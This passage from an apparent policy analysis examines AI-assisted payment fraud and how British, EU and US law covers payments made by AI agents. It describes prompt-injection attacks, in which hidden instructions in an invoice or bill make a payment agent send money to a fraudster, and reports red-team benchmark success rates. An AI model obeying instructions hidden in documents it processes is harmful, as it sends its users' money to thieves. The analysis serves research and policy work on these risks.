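*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article mainly about environmental and safety hazards, treats the dilemma as real but less severe than it sounds, because knowledge of a danger and control over it vary separately. A new factory process may give off pollutants that chemists already understand. Congress similarly understood the opportunity that cash cards gave thieves. The dangers of nuclear power and civil aviation are hard to calculate but manageable, because technically competent organisations run these systems, so regulators can build in several layers of protection. Payment regulators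 have a similar advantage when payments pass through an intermediary.

The comparison with sulphur dioxide is limited because launderers adapt to regulation. The article also lists, among the hardest risks to manage, those that depend on how people respond to an innovation. Launderers moved from e-gold to Liberty Reserve and sent ransom money through the exchange that did not check its customers. It is therefore much easier to predict the type of crime than the firm it will pass through.

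*The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) advises making decisions that are easy to correct, keeping several technical options open and limiting the damage an error can do, rather than seeking better forecasts of social effects. The E-Money Directive, with its scheduled review, came close to this approach.

Collingridge also preferred systems of many small units to a few very large ones, since society can change course more easily if it does not depend on any one unit. This advice suits payments less well because supervisors find a few large firms much easier to watch, as FinCEN's slowness with small bitcoin traders suggests.

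### The pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses the term "pacing problem" for technology's tendency to move faster than the rules that govern it. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he said that regulators traditionally look at safety and efficacy, while new technologies also raise questions outside their usual work, such as privacy. He co-edited the standard collection on the subject, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Writers in this field expect some old rules to stop fitting, as did the European definition of e-money, which was written for chip cards. They also expect some new products to have no rules at all, and e-gold went for years without clear ones.

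The speed of technological change explains the overall record poorly, though. The longest delays in the table involve cash laundering and ordinary bank accounts, which changed slowly. Rules came early for cash machines and stablecoins, which were much newer. FinCEN issued its guidance when Bitcoin was four years old, whereas the Bank Secrecy Act went largely unused for fifteen years. Neglect, opposition and doubts about authority caused more of the delay than new technology did.

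One response to the pacing problem is to write broad standards that can cover new products. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the choice between a detailed rule and a broad standard is largely a choice about when to work out what the law requires. A detailed rule takes more work to write, while a standard leaves firms, officials and courts to work out its meaning case by case. That makes standards attractive when nobody knows what the next product will look like. But they can leave people guessing whether the law applies to them, as bitcoin miners had to in 2013 when it was unclear whether they were money transmitters.

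Scheduled reviews address the opposite danger, that a detailed rule will outlive its usefulness. Romano recommends them for laws passed in a crisis, but someone has to carry them out on time, and even the E-Money Directive's review was late.

Marchant prefers to govern the newest technologies with soft law, meaning codes, guidelines and principles that no court enforces. *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* concedes that soft law is far from perfect but defends it as better than the alternatives. Britain's voluntary code on scams gives this some support, since its members refunded far more of their customers' losses than most firms outside it did. But a regulator was watching those banks, and a consumer group was demanding binding rules. FATF's 2015 guidance on virtual-currency exchanges was also voluntary, and it had little effect until binding standards followed.

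### How good are official forecasts?

Many governments and international bodies practise horizon scanning, a regular search for early signs of problems. Few go back and count how many of their warnings came true.

In financial crime, FATF has come closest to foresight. After its members first worried about digital cash, it found that the new technologies were still limited to small consumer payments, according to American Banker's *High-Tech Money Laundering Limited To Small Potatoes for Now*. It returned to the subject in October 2006 with a study of prepaid cards, internet payments, mobile payments and digital precious metals, the category that included e-gold. FATF (2006) thought all of them were open to abuse, particularly through offshore providers, but believed its existing Recommendations covered the weaknesses, as Money Laundering Bulletin's *FATF reports on risk of new payments methods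 and corporate vehicles* noted at the time.

Four years later, FATF's *Money Laundering Using New Payment Methods* compared those "potential risks" with the "actual risks" in 33 case studies. Use of the new methods had grown, and so had the number of discovered abuses. The comparison is useful, but it can't show how often the predicted risks materialized, because it relied on cases the police had already detected. The 2006 study was hardly a forecast for digital precious metals, since criminals had by then been using e-gold routinely for at least two years.

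Britain's experience with cybercrime was more discouraging. In 2004 the government's Foresight programme published a project, sponsored by the Home Office, that sketched three scenarios for 2018. Foresight's *Cyber Trust and Crime Prevention Mid-Term Review* (2009) found that the research had settled its conclusions a year too soon. It missed the change that matters most for payment fraud, from hackers who attacked famous websites for prestige to organised criminals who quietly stole bank details for profit.

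Government departments also largely put the work aside, which Foresight blamed mainly on staff turnover. Few of the officials who had handled the project were still in the same job four years later, and most of their successors had never heard of it. The project did influence about £60 million of research funding. The review is based on replies from roughly 30 percent of the 140 or so people contacted, and those who replied may have been the most interested.

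Participants in a later exercise reported much better results. In 2012, the International Cyber Security Protection Alliance started Project 2020 with experts from Europol, the EU's police agency, to imagine cybercrime eight years ahead. Trend Micro, a security company that took part, turned the scenarios into a web series to reach people outside the profession, according to its *Future Imperfect*. The participants later concluded that 84 percent of the cybercrimes they had anticipated had appeared, according to *Uncertainty is no excuse for failing to prepare*, a report from M3AAWG, an industry group that fights online abuse.

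That figure should be read with caution, because the scenario writers graded their own work and counted a crime as having appeared whether it ruined thousands of people or a handful. Many of the crimes were probably in use in some form by 2012, so a forecaster who predicted only that existing crimes would continue might have scored well too. The figure also leaves out any crimes that nobody anticipated. ICSPA's *Project 2020 Scenarios for the Future of Cybercrime* did say that the scenarios were not predictions of a single future.

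The most careful evaluation comes from medicine. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (2004) used the methods for evaluating diagnostic tests to assess the National Horizon Scanning Centre, which warned the British health service about important new technologies. Experts judged each technology's impact three to five years after the prediction. The centre had flagged 71 percent of the technologies that proved important and correctly passed over 73 percent of the rest, but only 14 percent of those it flagged proved important.

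The figure is low because few technologies turn out to be important. The results imply that about six in every hundred were. The centre would have caught four of those six, but it would also have raised false alarms about roughly 25 of the other 94. The 71 percent is uncertain too, with a confidence interval from 36 to 92 percent, because there were so few important technologies to catch. The study also notes that a warning may prevent the impact it predicts and so look false afterwards, just as a successful early rule may look unnecessary.

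Nobody has run a comparable test on payment crime, and criminals may be easier or harder to predict than medicines. If the proportions were similar, a regulator who wrote a detailed law after every warning would be wrong about six times in seven, and each mistake would burden firms that had done nothing wrong. A definition already broad enough to cover the new product does much less harm when the warning proves false, but the regulator still has to notice when one proves true.

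## Has a crime wave involving AI agents begun?

Police forces and security firms now warn regularly about artificial intelligence (AI) and payments. Some of the warnings have come true, but mostly those about scams in which a person still sends the money. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, including payments, with little human involvement. Few known crimes have involved one. The warnings tend to run three crimes together:

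- In an AI-assisted scam, a criminal uses AI to deceive or threaten a person, for instance by imitating a relative's voice.
- In agent hijacking, a criminal tricks or takes over an AI system that works for somebody else.
- In agent laundering, an AI agent moves criminal money on a launderer's behalf.

| Crime | First known use | Routine | Main rule so far | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted scams | 2019 | By 2025 | In Britain, refunds for deceived payers, 2024 | October 2024 |
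| Agent hijacking | 2025 | Not yet | Payment laws that assume a human payer | No known case |
| Agent laundering | Unconfirmed | No evidence that it is | FATF's duty to assess new technologies, 2012 | No known case |

### Scams that use AI

In March 2019 the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier after a phone call from someone who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent company. The firm's insurer believed criminals had used AI software to imitate the voice. Such imitations of voices, faces or videos are called deepfakes.

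Six years later they were common. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, a horizon scan of December 2025, describes a video conference in which criminals posed as a company's senior executives and got its chief financial officer to transfer $25 million. It also describes criminals who combine stolen identity documents with their own details and use deepfakes to get past a bank's facial recognition. This second method defeats the bank's customer due diligence without any customer making a mistake.

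The best British numbers come from Report Fraud, the national reporting service run by the City of London Police. The police counted 956 reports in 2025–26 in which the victim identified AI as a factor, up from 193 the year before, and losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Investment fraud made up the largest share and often used fake videos of celebrities recommending a scheme.

The police counts give a rise of 395 percent, but RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from a British security think tank, quotes 370 percent from the assessment itself. A rise of 370 percent from 193 would give about 907 reports, so the two percentages cannot come from the same pair of counts. The 395 percent figure is safer to quote because anyone can check it. Investment Week's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026)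 probably relies on the police counts, but its headline applies them to investment scams alone.

Both percentages somewhat overstate the growth of the crime. Britain replaced its old reporting service, Action Fraud, with Report Fraud during that year, and the new service collects more detail from victims. The Record's *UK account-hack losses surge as new reporting system exposes hidden cases* reports that the police warned against simple comparisons with the previous year for hacked accounts, where 92 percent of the reports involving a loss came in the second half of the year. The same caution very likely applies to reports that mention AI. Losses in the cases labelled as AI were also small, at about 0.3 percent of the £3.2 billion in fraud losses that Report Fraud recorded over the year.

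American figures are much larger. The FBI counted AI separately for the first time in its report on 2025, and found more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of that, or about 7 percent of all investment-scam losses Americans reported. INTERPOL (2026), the international police organisation, has linked AI to more than half of cybercrime in Africa. Shares of 0.3 percent, 7 percent and more than half are too far apart to reflect differences between criminals, and most of the gap probably comes from what each body counts as AI.

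### How a case gets the label

The British and American counts depend on what victims report. Someone fooled by a fake video or a letter written by a chatbot will not mention AI if they never learn it was used. The FBI accepts that its total may be too low for this reason. Other victims may blame AI for a trick that an ordinary impersonator could have managed. Some British victims believe that criminals cloned their voices to get through telephone banking security, but customers have little way of knowing how a stranger passed the check.

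Chainalysis, the virtual-asset tracing company, looks for blockchain payments from scam operations to sellers of AI tools, so it does not need to ask victims. Operations with such a link took $3.2 million on average, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for the others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*.

That ratio has since become one of the most quoted statistics on the subject. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) cites Chainalysis for an estimate that AI-enabled fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than other fraud, and INTERPOL's press release (2026) left out the word "estimated". But Chainalysis measured revenue, not profit, and only in cryptocurrency scams. Its comparison also doesn't show that AI caused the difference, since large, well-organised gangs are more likely to buy AI tools. The Next Web's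 *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* adds that the linked operations received about nine times as many transfers a day. This is equally consistent with AI helping gangs to reach more people and with big gangs buying more software.

TRM Labs, like its competitor Chainalysis, sells tools for catching the criminals it counts. It observed a rise of nearly 500 percent in AI-enabled scams over a year. Its *Artificial intelligence* scores the use of AI across cryptocurrency crime at 54 out of 100 and finds it most advanced in scams.

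AI-assisted scams were routine by 2025, even allowing for many mislabelled cases. Evidence from several countries, gathered by several methods, is consistent on this. The British refund rules of October 2024 were therefore slightly early for these scams, though late for authorised push payment fraud in general. They protect a deceived customer whether the voice on the telephone is human or synthetic, and they took effect before synthetic voices became common. The $50 cap on credit-card losses was likewise in force before the counterfeiting of the 1980s, and protected customers against it.

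INTERPOL's assessment also states that AI agents can plan and carry out entire fraud schemes, from choosing victims to writing ransom notes. Its source is an August 2025 report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, about a hacker who used the company's coding agent to extort money from at least 17 organisations. The agent did much of a skilled criminal's work, but it worked for the criminal, and the victims were people deciding whether to pay. The case is therefore an example of AI-assisted crime rather than evidence about payment agents.

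### When the AI system is the victim

Criminals first moved from deceiving people to deceiving people's software in shopping. In January 2026 the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration, and its website closed after Next bought the brand. Criminals set up imitations of the site to deceive customers who were still looking for it. By June, the scam-checking service Ask Silver had found that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, was recommending some of these fake shops. Futurism's *ChatGPT caught recommending scam products* reports that asking for popular Russell & Bromley bags was enough to get such a recommendation.

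National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* says that scam sites were getting hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations and taking payment for goods that never arrived. It doesn't say how many people were victims. It claims that criminals are "poisoning" the models by planting documents in their training data, but this goes beyond the evidence. In the 2025 study it cites, Alexandra Souly and colleagues made a model misbehave by planting about 250 documents themselves, which doesn't show that criminals have done the same. A simpler explanation is that a chatbot searching the web for a closed shop found the imitations. That does not cover every case, since one of the five cloned sites on the agency's list appears to imitate Dunelm, a homeware chain that is still trading.

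FATF's scan includes a similar trick against programmers. AI coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and criminals publish harmful packages under the invented names. In both cases the criminal sets up something the AI system is likely to recommend, but a person still makes the final decision, and buyers could in principle check the web address before paying.

In March 2025 an intruder broke into the control panel of AIXBT, an automated cryptocurrency commentator with its own wallet, and made it send away 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. March 2025 is a reasonable date for the first theft by agent hijacking, although the intruder took over the controls and did not have to fool the AI model.

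The largest theft with a hijacked AI tool took place in late October 2026, when hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea. According to Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported in November, the hackers prepared for months, using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool, one of Binance's own, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

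Segal's reading is plausible. North Korean hackers carried out the huge theft of February 2025 without hijacking an AI tool, so they might well have found another way into Binance. Still, a company that gives an AI tool access to its systems gives intruders one more thing to take over, and in this case they used it. Counting the case as AI crime would add a sum about seven times the FBI's total for AI crime in 2025, but that sum comes from one intrusion by a state-backed group and does not show that agent hijacking is routine.

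### Testing agents that can pay

The main worry about payment agents is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads so that the system acts on them. In a hypothetical example from RUSI, a very small business lets an agent settle invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster. The owner has not clicked on or approved anything, and the payment may not qualify for either of Britain's two refund schemes.

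The attack is possible because a language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text, and cannot always tell them apart. Researchers have measured how often the attack succeeds.

AgentDojo, a widely used test that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, places an AI agent in simulated settings, including a bank account. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill that contains a hidden instruction to send money elsewhere. Researchers record whether the agent completes the task and whether it obeys the hidden instruction. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute ran the test on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest previously known attack worked in 11 percent of cases, while the best of the new attacks the institute designed for that model worked in 81 percent. Trying each attack 25 times raised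 the average success rate from 57 to 80 percent.

A public competition produced a much lower success rate per attempt. Andy Zou and colleagues reported in 2025 that contestants launched about 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents. More than 60,000 of them, about 3 percent, succeeded, including some that got an agent to carry out forbidden financial transactions. But attacks succeeded against most of the agents within 10 to 100 attempts, and a criminal can send a hundred emails for almost nothing.

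Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, came closest to testing a market. It simulated one in which customers' agents searched for a business, compared offers and paid. Some businesses cheated, using methods from invented awards to prompt injection. When a business used prompt injection, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and two smaller models sent it all their payments. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every method.

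The choice of model matters a great deal, and the better models have been improving. Anthropic found in August 2025 that attacks on its browser agent worked 23.6 percent of the time without special defences and 11.2 percent with them. By November it put the rate for a newer model at about 1 percent, on a different test with a more persistent attacker. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it said that 1 percent was still a meaningful risk. If ten thousand agents read the same poisoned web page, a 1 percent rate would mean about a hundred thefts.

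These results don't translate directly into losses. The tests had no safeguards between the agent and the money, whereas a real bank can cap an agent's spending, delay a payment to a new recipient or ask the customer to confirm it. The testers also had time to study a particular model, but criminals can do the same and have more reason to. The models tested are all at least a year old, a long time in this field, so the success rates are better evidence that the weakness exists than of how large it is in December 2026.

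### Agents that move criminal money

The main document on laundering by AI agents is FATF's scan, which sorts the dangers by how sure FATF is of them. FATF treats the use of AI to create fake people and events as already happening. It lists "fully automated laundering pipelines", which AI agents would run with minimal human oversight, among the potential risks, under a heading that calls them "known-unknowns". Such agents might spot weak points in the financial system and reroute payments as banks respond. FATF considers general AI, with human-like reasoning across all subjects, further off and calls it theoretical.

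The scan then sketches four scenarios:

- AI systems produce false paperwork that makes payments look like ordinary business.
- A professional launderer's agents spread money over many small transactions.
- Agents manage a large network of accounts in other people's names.
- An AI adviser searches laws and public records for countries where sanctions are easy to evade.

FATF writes that several of its scenarios draw on real cases but doesn't identify which ones. In the scenario about other people's accounts, millions of dollars a month pass through gambling and gaming platforms, a detail specific enough to suggest an actual investigation. But even if the scenario is based on a real network of borrowed accounts, an AI agent may not have run it.

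No prosecution has publicly settled the question, and FATF does not name one. The agents described in INTERPOL's key findings of March 2026 commit fraud but do not launder the proceeds. INTERPOL describes fraudsters working with specialised laundering networks and marketplaces that sell laundering as a service, much as they did before.

This is weaker evidence of absence than it would be for other crimes. Scam victims complain, and a company whose agent has paid a thief eventually notices the missing money. But nobody loses money directly when an agent launders drug proceeds, so nobody reports it. A bank that sees the accounts, amounts and times of payments may suspect that software is scheduling them, but launderers have used ordinary scripts for that for years, and an agent that plans its own route could leave much the same trail. Investigators would normally need the launderer's computers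 to tell the difference. The first laundering by an agent may therefore already have happened, and its date will probably become known only years later, if at all.

On paper, FATF had a rule in place early. The scan calls Recommendation 15 a strong foundation for dealing with autonomous agents and adds no new duty. Instead, it suggests that banks invest in better detection, such as software that looks for suspicious patterns across networks of accounts. Recommendation 15 calls for risk assessments, but a launderer who builds an agent will not write one.

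### How many payments agents make

The size of any wave of agent hijacking depends on how much money agents handle. Criminals had little reason to target Mondex because hardly anyone used it.

Published figures mostly measure AI use in shopping rather than payments by AI agents. John Lewis, the British department store, said that AI agents made 2.5 percent of searches in September 2026, up from 0.3 percent a year earlier, according to RUSI. *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report* (Apetrei, 2026) describes a survey by the data company Experian in which 31 percent of consumers said they had used AI tools for online shopping and transactions. That would include someone who asked a chatbot for gift ideas and then paid by card as usual. Only 17 percent were comfortable relying on AI for decisions about financial services.

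Counts of actual payments are scarcer and smaller. In December 2025 Visa announced that it and its partners had completed hundreds of payments that agents had started. The number must be far higher a year later, because several large technology companies are promoting shopping agents, but card networks and banks do not yet routinely publish such counts.

A rough calculation shows how hard an early wave would be to detect. British victims of authorised push payment fraud lost £576.4 million in 2025, according to UK Finance. If AI agents handled 1 percent of the payments exposed to such fraud and were fooled as often as people are, the losses would be about £6 million a year. If agents were fooled ten times as often, the losses would be about £58 million. The national total fell by about £98 million in 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI agents, so the smaller loss would be indistinguishable from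 ordinary variation, and the larger one could be mistaken for a bad year unless banks recorded which payments agents had made.

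## Which existing rules reach a payment made by an AI agent?

Lawmakers in Britain, the European Union and the United States wrote their payment laws for human payers, so when an AI agent pays a thief, the refund depends on how a court or an ombudsman interprets words such as "consent", "deceive" and "person". Anti-money-laundering rules are easier to apply because they cover banks and exchanges, whoever or whatever starts a payment, but they don't cover wallets that no firm holds.

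### An invoice with hidden instructions

RUSI's hypothetical invoice is a good test of British law. Suppose the business is a joinery workshop with three employees, and its owner, Ewa, lets an agent pay invoices under £1,000. A fraudster sends a copy of her timber supplier's invoice for £950, with hidden instructions for the agent to use new bank details. The agent pays the fraudster over Faster Payments. Ewa finds out two weeks later, when the real supplier asks for the money.

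Ewa can claim a refund from her bank by arguing that she never authorised the payment, or that she is a victim of APP fraud. The two claims lead to different refunds, and both could fail.

| If the payment counts as | Ewa gets back | When | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | £950, or £915 if the bank may deduct £35 for misappropriated payment details | By the end of the business day after the bank learns of it | Her bank |
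| APP fraud | £850 to £950, depending on whether the bank deducts the optional £100 | Normally within five business days | Her bank and the fraudster's bank |
| Neither | Nothing | | Ewa |

### Did the owner consent?

*The Payment Services Regulations 2017* treat a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer may consent in advance, in a form agreed with the bank. Ewa therefore doesn't have to approve each invoice for the payments to be authorised.

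Ewa's bank can argue that she knowingly let the agent pay invoices under £1,000 and that this was one of them. Ewa can answer that she agreed to pay her suppliers, not someone who had slipped instructions into a document. RUSI distinguishes permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from wider discretion to choose recipients, and finds the rules unclear on which of these a customer grants by setting up an agent. The law firm Pinsent Masons sees the same difficulty when a user gives an agent a budget of £100 a month, because the user has not specifically authorised any single payment.

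Much probably depends on how the agent reached the account:

- **With Ewa's password.** Her bank never agreed to this form of consent, which helps her. But customers must take all reasonable steps to keep their security details safe, and a customer who fails to do so through gross negligence bears the whole loss.
- **Through a payment initiation service provider**, a licensed firm that starts payments from a customer's bank account at the customer's request. Such a firm may not change the payee that the customer has given it. If Ewa had entered her supplier's details and the firm's agent replaced them, the firm would have broken this rule. If she had left the agent to read the details off the invoice, there was no earlier payee to change.
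- **Through a service her bank designed for agents.** The bank's terms could then define the consent and set a spending limit. Narrow terms would protect her, but the bank writes them.

The burden of proof helps Ewa a little. If she denies authorising the payment, her bank must prove that it was authenticated and that no fault in the bank's service affected it. A record that someone used the right credentials is not necessarily enough to prove that she consented. But an agent following hidden text is not a fault in the bank's service. And the best evidence of what Ewa agreed to may be her instructions to the agent, which the bank never saw.

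Another rule might stop the payment before anyone argues about consent. British banks must normally ask for a second proof of identity, such as approval in the customer's banking app, before sending £950 online to a new recipient. If the bank fails to ask when the law requires it, a customer who has not acted fraudulently owes nothing for an unauthorised payment. If the bank does ask, and Ewa approves the payment without noticing the new details, a person has made the decision, so the APP fraud rules very likely protect her. Ewa's claim is therefore weakest when the payment goes through without a person checking it.

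### Did the fraudster deceive a consumer?

PSR (2024) defined an APP scam for payment firms as involving dishonest conduct to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into transferring money. Ewa's workshop counts as a consumer because the rules also protect very small businesses and charities. But the fraudster manipulated software, and RUSI notes that the rules do not specify what happens in that case.

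The PSR's consolidated guidance, *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), addresses two similar situations. If an accountant makes a scam payment for a client, it is potentially covered provided the client personally authorised it, but Ewa did not personally authorise this payment. If a customer hands control of an account to a fraudster, the fraudster's payments are not covered, though they may count as unauthorised under the 2017 Regulations. Ewa's fraudster never controlled her account in the ordinary sense, but did cause the agent to send a particular sum to a particular place.

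Ewa's lawyer could still argue that the refund scheme covers her payment. The guidance covers all types of APP fraud, whatever the method. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which ordered the scheme, requires only that the payment followed "fraud or dishonesty", so it was the regulator, not Parliament, that added the requirement that a consumer be deceived. A company can only be deceived through whoever acts for it. If Ewa's bookkeeper had fallen for the invoice, the business would clearly have been deceived, and an agent doing the same job is arguably no different.

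English courts had doubted that anyone could deceive a machine, so the Fraud Act 2006 provided that a false statement to a device designed to respond to communications can count as fraud, even if no human is involved. The fraudster who sent the invoice has therefore very probably committed a crime against Ewa, even if she does not qualify as a victim under the refund rules.

Ewa's bank could argue that the payment was not unauthorised, because she approved it in advance, and that it was not an APP scam, because nobody deceived her. Each argument is reasonable by itself, but together they could leave her with nothing. The PSR does not rule on individual complaints, so the first decisions on cases like hers may come from the Financial Ombudsman Service, which hears complaints from very small businesses and decides what is fair and reasonable in each case.

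Ewa could also make a claim against the company that sold her the agent, but software contracts often limit the seller's liability. Freshfields (2026), another law firm, warns that payment firms' total exposure could be significant because agents can authorise so many payments so quickly. It suggests that payment firms share the risk with agent developers by contract.

### An American household bill

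Ewa's workshop would have less protection under American law. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects only consumers, so a business has to rely on state commercial law, which generally lets a bank charge the business for any payment that passed a reasonable security procedure the two had agreed on.

The Act fits a consumer case better. Suppose Grace, who lives in Ohio, gives an agent her online banking password so that it can pay her household bills. Hidden text in a fake electricity bill makes the agent send $600 to a thief. Regulation E limits her loss only if the transfer was unauthorised.

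Under the regulation's official commentary, a customer who gives someone access, such as by lending a friend a cash card, bears the loss even if that person exceeds the authority given. This lasts until the customer tells the bank that the permission is over. A password also counts as access, because the definition quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* covers any "card, code, or other means of access" the consumer can use to start a transfer.

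Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies the same rule to AI. The law firm considers disputes between customers and banks largely settled, because customers who share their login details with a person or an AI agent are responsible for the resulting payments. The main exceptions are when the bank had notice that the permission had ended or broke its own security procedures. Goodwin thinks the real legal risk lies in disputes between users and the companies whose platforms start the payments.

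The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), which represents American retail banks, calls the application of consumer protection rules to agentic payments "uncertain". It compares the present with 1978, when electronic payments were as new as agents are now.

It is unclear who started Grace's transfer. Regulation E's definition of a person includes companies but not software. If the agent runs on its developer's servers, the developer is arguably the person to whom Grace gave access. If it runs on her laptop, she arguably made the payment herself with a faulty tool. On either view she bears the loss. She could argue instead that the thief, who certainly had no authority, started the transfer through her agent. The CFPB's 2021 guidance supports her indirectly, but it concerns fraudsters who obtain a customer's password, and Grace's thief never had hers. Goodwin's reading fits the existing text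 better, but it is harder to defend as policy because the commentary was written with relatives and co-workers in mind, whom the customer had chosen to trust.

If Grace tells her bank to stop accepting the agent's payments, she is protected from then on. That works only if the bank can distinguish the agent's payments from hers, which is difficult when both log in with the same password.

Private companies have started writing their own rules. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* describes a Google protocol that puts one cryptographic signature on a consumer's stated limits and another on the contents of a purchase. If hidden instructions change the purchase, the signatures should no longer match. Chargeflow, which sells payment-dispute software, reports that Visa added duties for agent platforms on 24 October 2026 but no separate dispute rules for purchases made by agents.

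A signed record of the customer's limits would help Ewa more than Grace. In Britain, it could show that Ewa had not consented to the payment, which would make it unauthorised. In the United States, it would show that Grace's agent exceeded its authority, but the commentary on Regulation E does not require the bank to reimburse her for that. Grace could still use the record in a claim against the developer.

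### Who the customer is when software pays

AML rules start with the account and who holds it. Software cannot own an account or be liable for a debt, so the customer of Ewa's bank is her business, and the bank's usual checks apply to that business.

FATF's standards also require banks to identify anyone who acts for a customer and check that the customer has authorised them, and the British money-laundering regulations are much the same. An AI agent is not a person and has no passport, so the duty does not fit it well. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, reports that the Mills Review, the FCA's study of AI in retail finance, called for firms to be able to verify both the human who grants the authority and the agent that uses it. The review recognised that Britain does not currently define agent identity and warned that the market's own standards might not work together.

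Several firms might have to report the £950. Ewa's money was legitimate before the fraud, so laundering begins only once the fraudster's account receives it, and the fraudster's bank is best placed to see it move on. According to the PSR, Ewa's bank must notify the fraudster's bank within two hours of her complaint. Either bank must file a suspicious activity report if it knows or suspects that someone is laundering money. Ewa's workshop has no such duty, and the agent's developer has one only if its business makes it a regulated firm, such as a payment initiation service provider.

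Agents also make it harder to judge whether a payment is suspicious. Banks look for payments that are unusual for the customer, but an agent may pay forty invoices at three in the morning because that is when it runs. If the bank has no record that the customer uses an agent, it may report harmless payments. Having that record could lead it to ignore unusual payments, which would help a launderer who uses software to make them.

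FinCEN's proposed rule of April 2026 on AML programmes covers eleven categories of firm. None is for AI developers, so a developer would fall under the rule only by doing something else on the list, such as transmitting money. The underlying statute makes persons in the United States whom supervisors can reach responsible for the AML programme, and requires them to perform the duty. A bank can use software to look for suspicious payments, but it probably can't hand the duty itself to an AI system. Commenters on an earlier draft of the rule asked about the statute's wording because they had compliance staff abroad.

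The proposal also aims to move banks' effort towards higher risks. FinCEN quotes the Treasury secretary's call to let firms "de-prioritize lower risks". The idea has merit, since banks have complained for years about paperwork on harmless customers. But in one of FATF's scenarios, AI agents spread dirty money over many small transactions, each of which would look low-risk.

### When the agent has its own wallet

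Now suppose Ewa's agent pays in stablecoins from a wallet it operates. The rules that apply depend mainly on who holds the cryptographic key that moves the coins.

If the developer holds the key, the developer is looking after other people's virtual assets and is very likely a VASP. It would have to identify Ewa, report suspicions and follow the Travel Rule. If the key is only on Ewa's computer, the wallet is unhosted, and when the agent pays another unhosted wallet, no firm has to check or report anything. If Ewa and the developer each hold part of the key, the answer is less clear. Under FinCEN's 2019 guidance, it depends on whether the provider has total independent control over the customer's money.

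American law also protects many of the developers. US Treasury's *Innovative Technologies to Counter Illicit Finance Involving Digital Assets* (2026) repeats the definition from the GENIUS Act of 2025. The definition covers businesses that exchange, transfer or hold digital assets for customers, but not those that develop "self-custodial software interfaces", meaning programs with which users control their own coins. A developer who sells Ewa such a program and never handles her money would probably fall outside it. FinCEN's 2019 guidance, however, covers programs that accept money and pass it on for others, and compares them to bitcoin kiosks, whose owner or operator has the duties even though a machine does the work.

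Other firms would see only parts of the transaction. The exchange where Ewa bought the stablecoins knows her identity and can see the coins leave for an unhosted wallet. The European check on whether the customer controls such a wallet is awkward to apply when a program holds the key. The coin's issuer may be able to freeze the thief's address, but it would have to act before the thief sold the coins. Ewa also could not claim an APP refund, because the British scheme does not cover payments in cryptocurrency.

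### What British supervisors have said

The FCA said in March 2026 that it would consider whether agentic payments needed changes to regulation. Payment Expert (2026) called this a notable step beyond the regulator's usual position of applying existing rules to new technology. By October the FCA was planning a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

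Four regulators then issued a joint statement on 30 October through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), where they coordinate their work. They were the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the communications regulator Ofcom, and the Information Commission, which oversees data protection. According to the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the statement explains how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents and how the four regulators will work together.

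On 16 November the same regulators wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers. DRCF (2026) describes the letter as an update on this work that also sets out what the regulators expect of firms bringing agents to market. Some firms had come forward early, but the regulators complained that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). Loosemore reads the letter as a warning to the large technology companies and criticises the government for having no published position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf.

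Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, in Britain eight days later, on 24 November. The CMA (2026) responded that day, repeating its guidance from earlier in the year that consumer protection law applies to agents as it does to any other product. Businesses must not mislead customers or leave out key information, and their terms must be fair. This law would help someone who uses Muse to shop for a family, but not Ewa, who is buying for her business.

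The FCA published its own expectations on 24 November too, in FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, it is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Its main points were:

- A company that calls itself a technology provider may still need authorisation, for instance if its agent provides payment services. Parliament sets that boundary.
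- Regulated firms and their senior managers stay responsible for compliance even if somebody else built the AI system.
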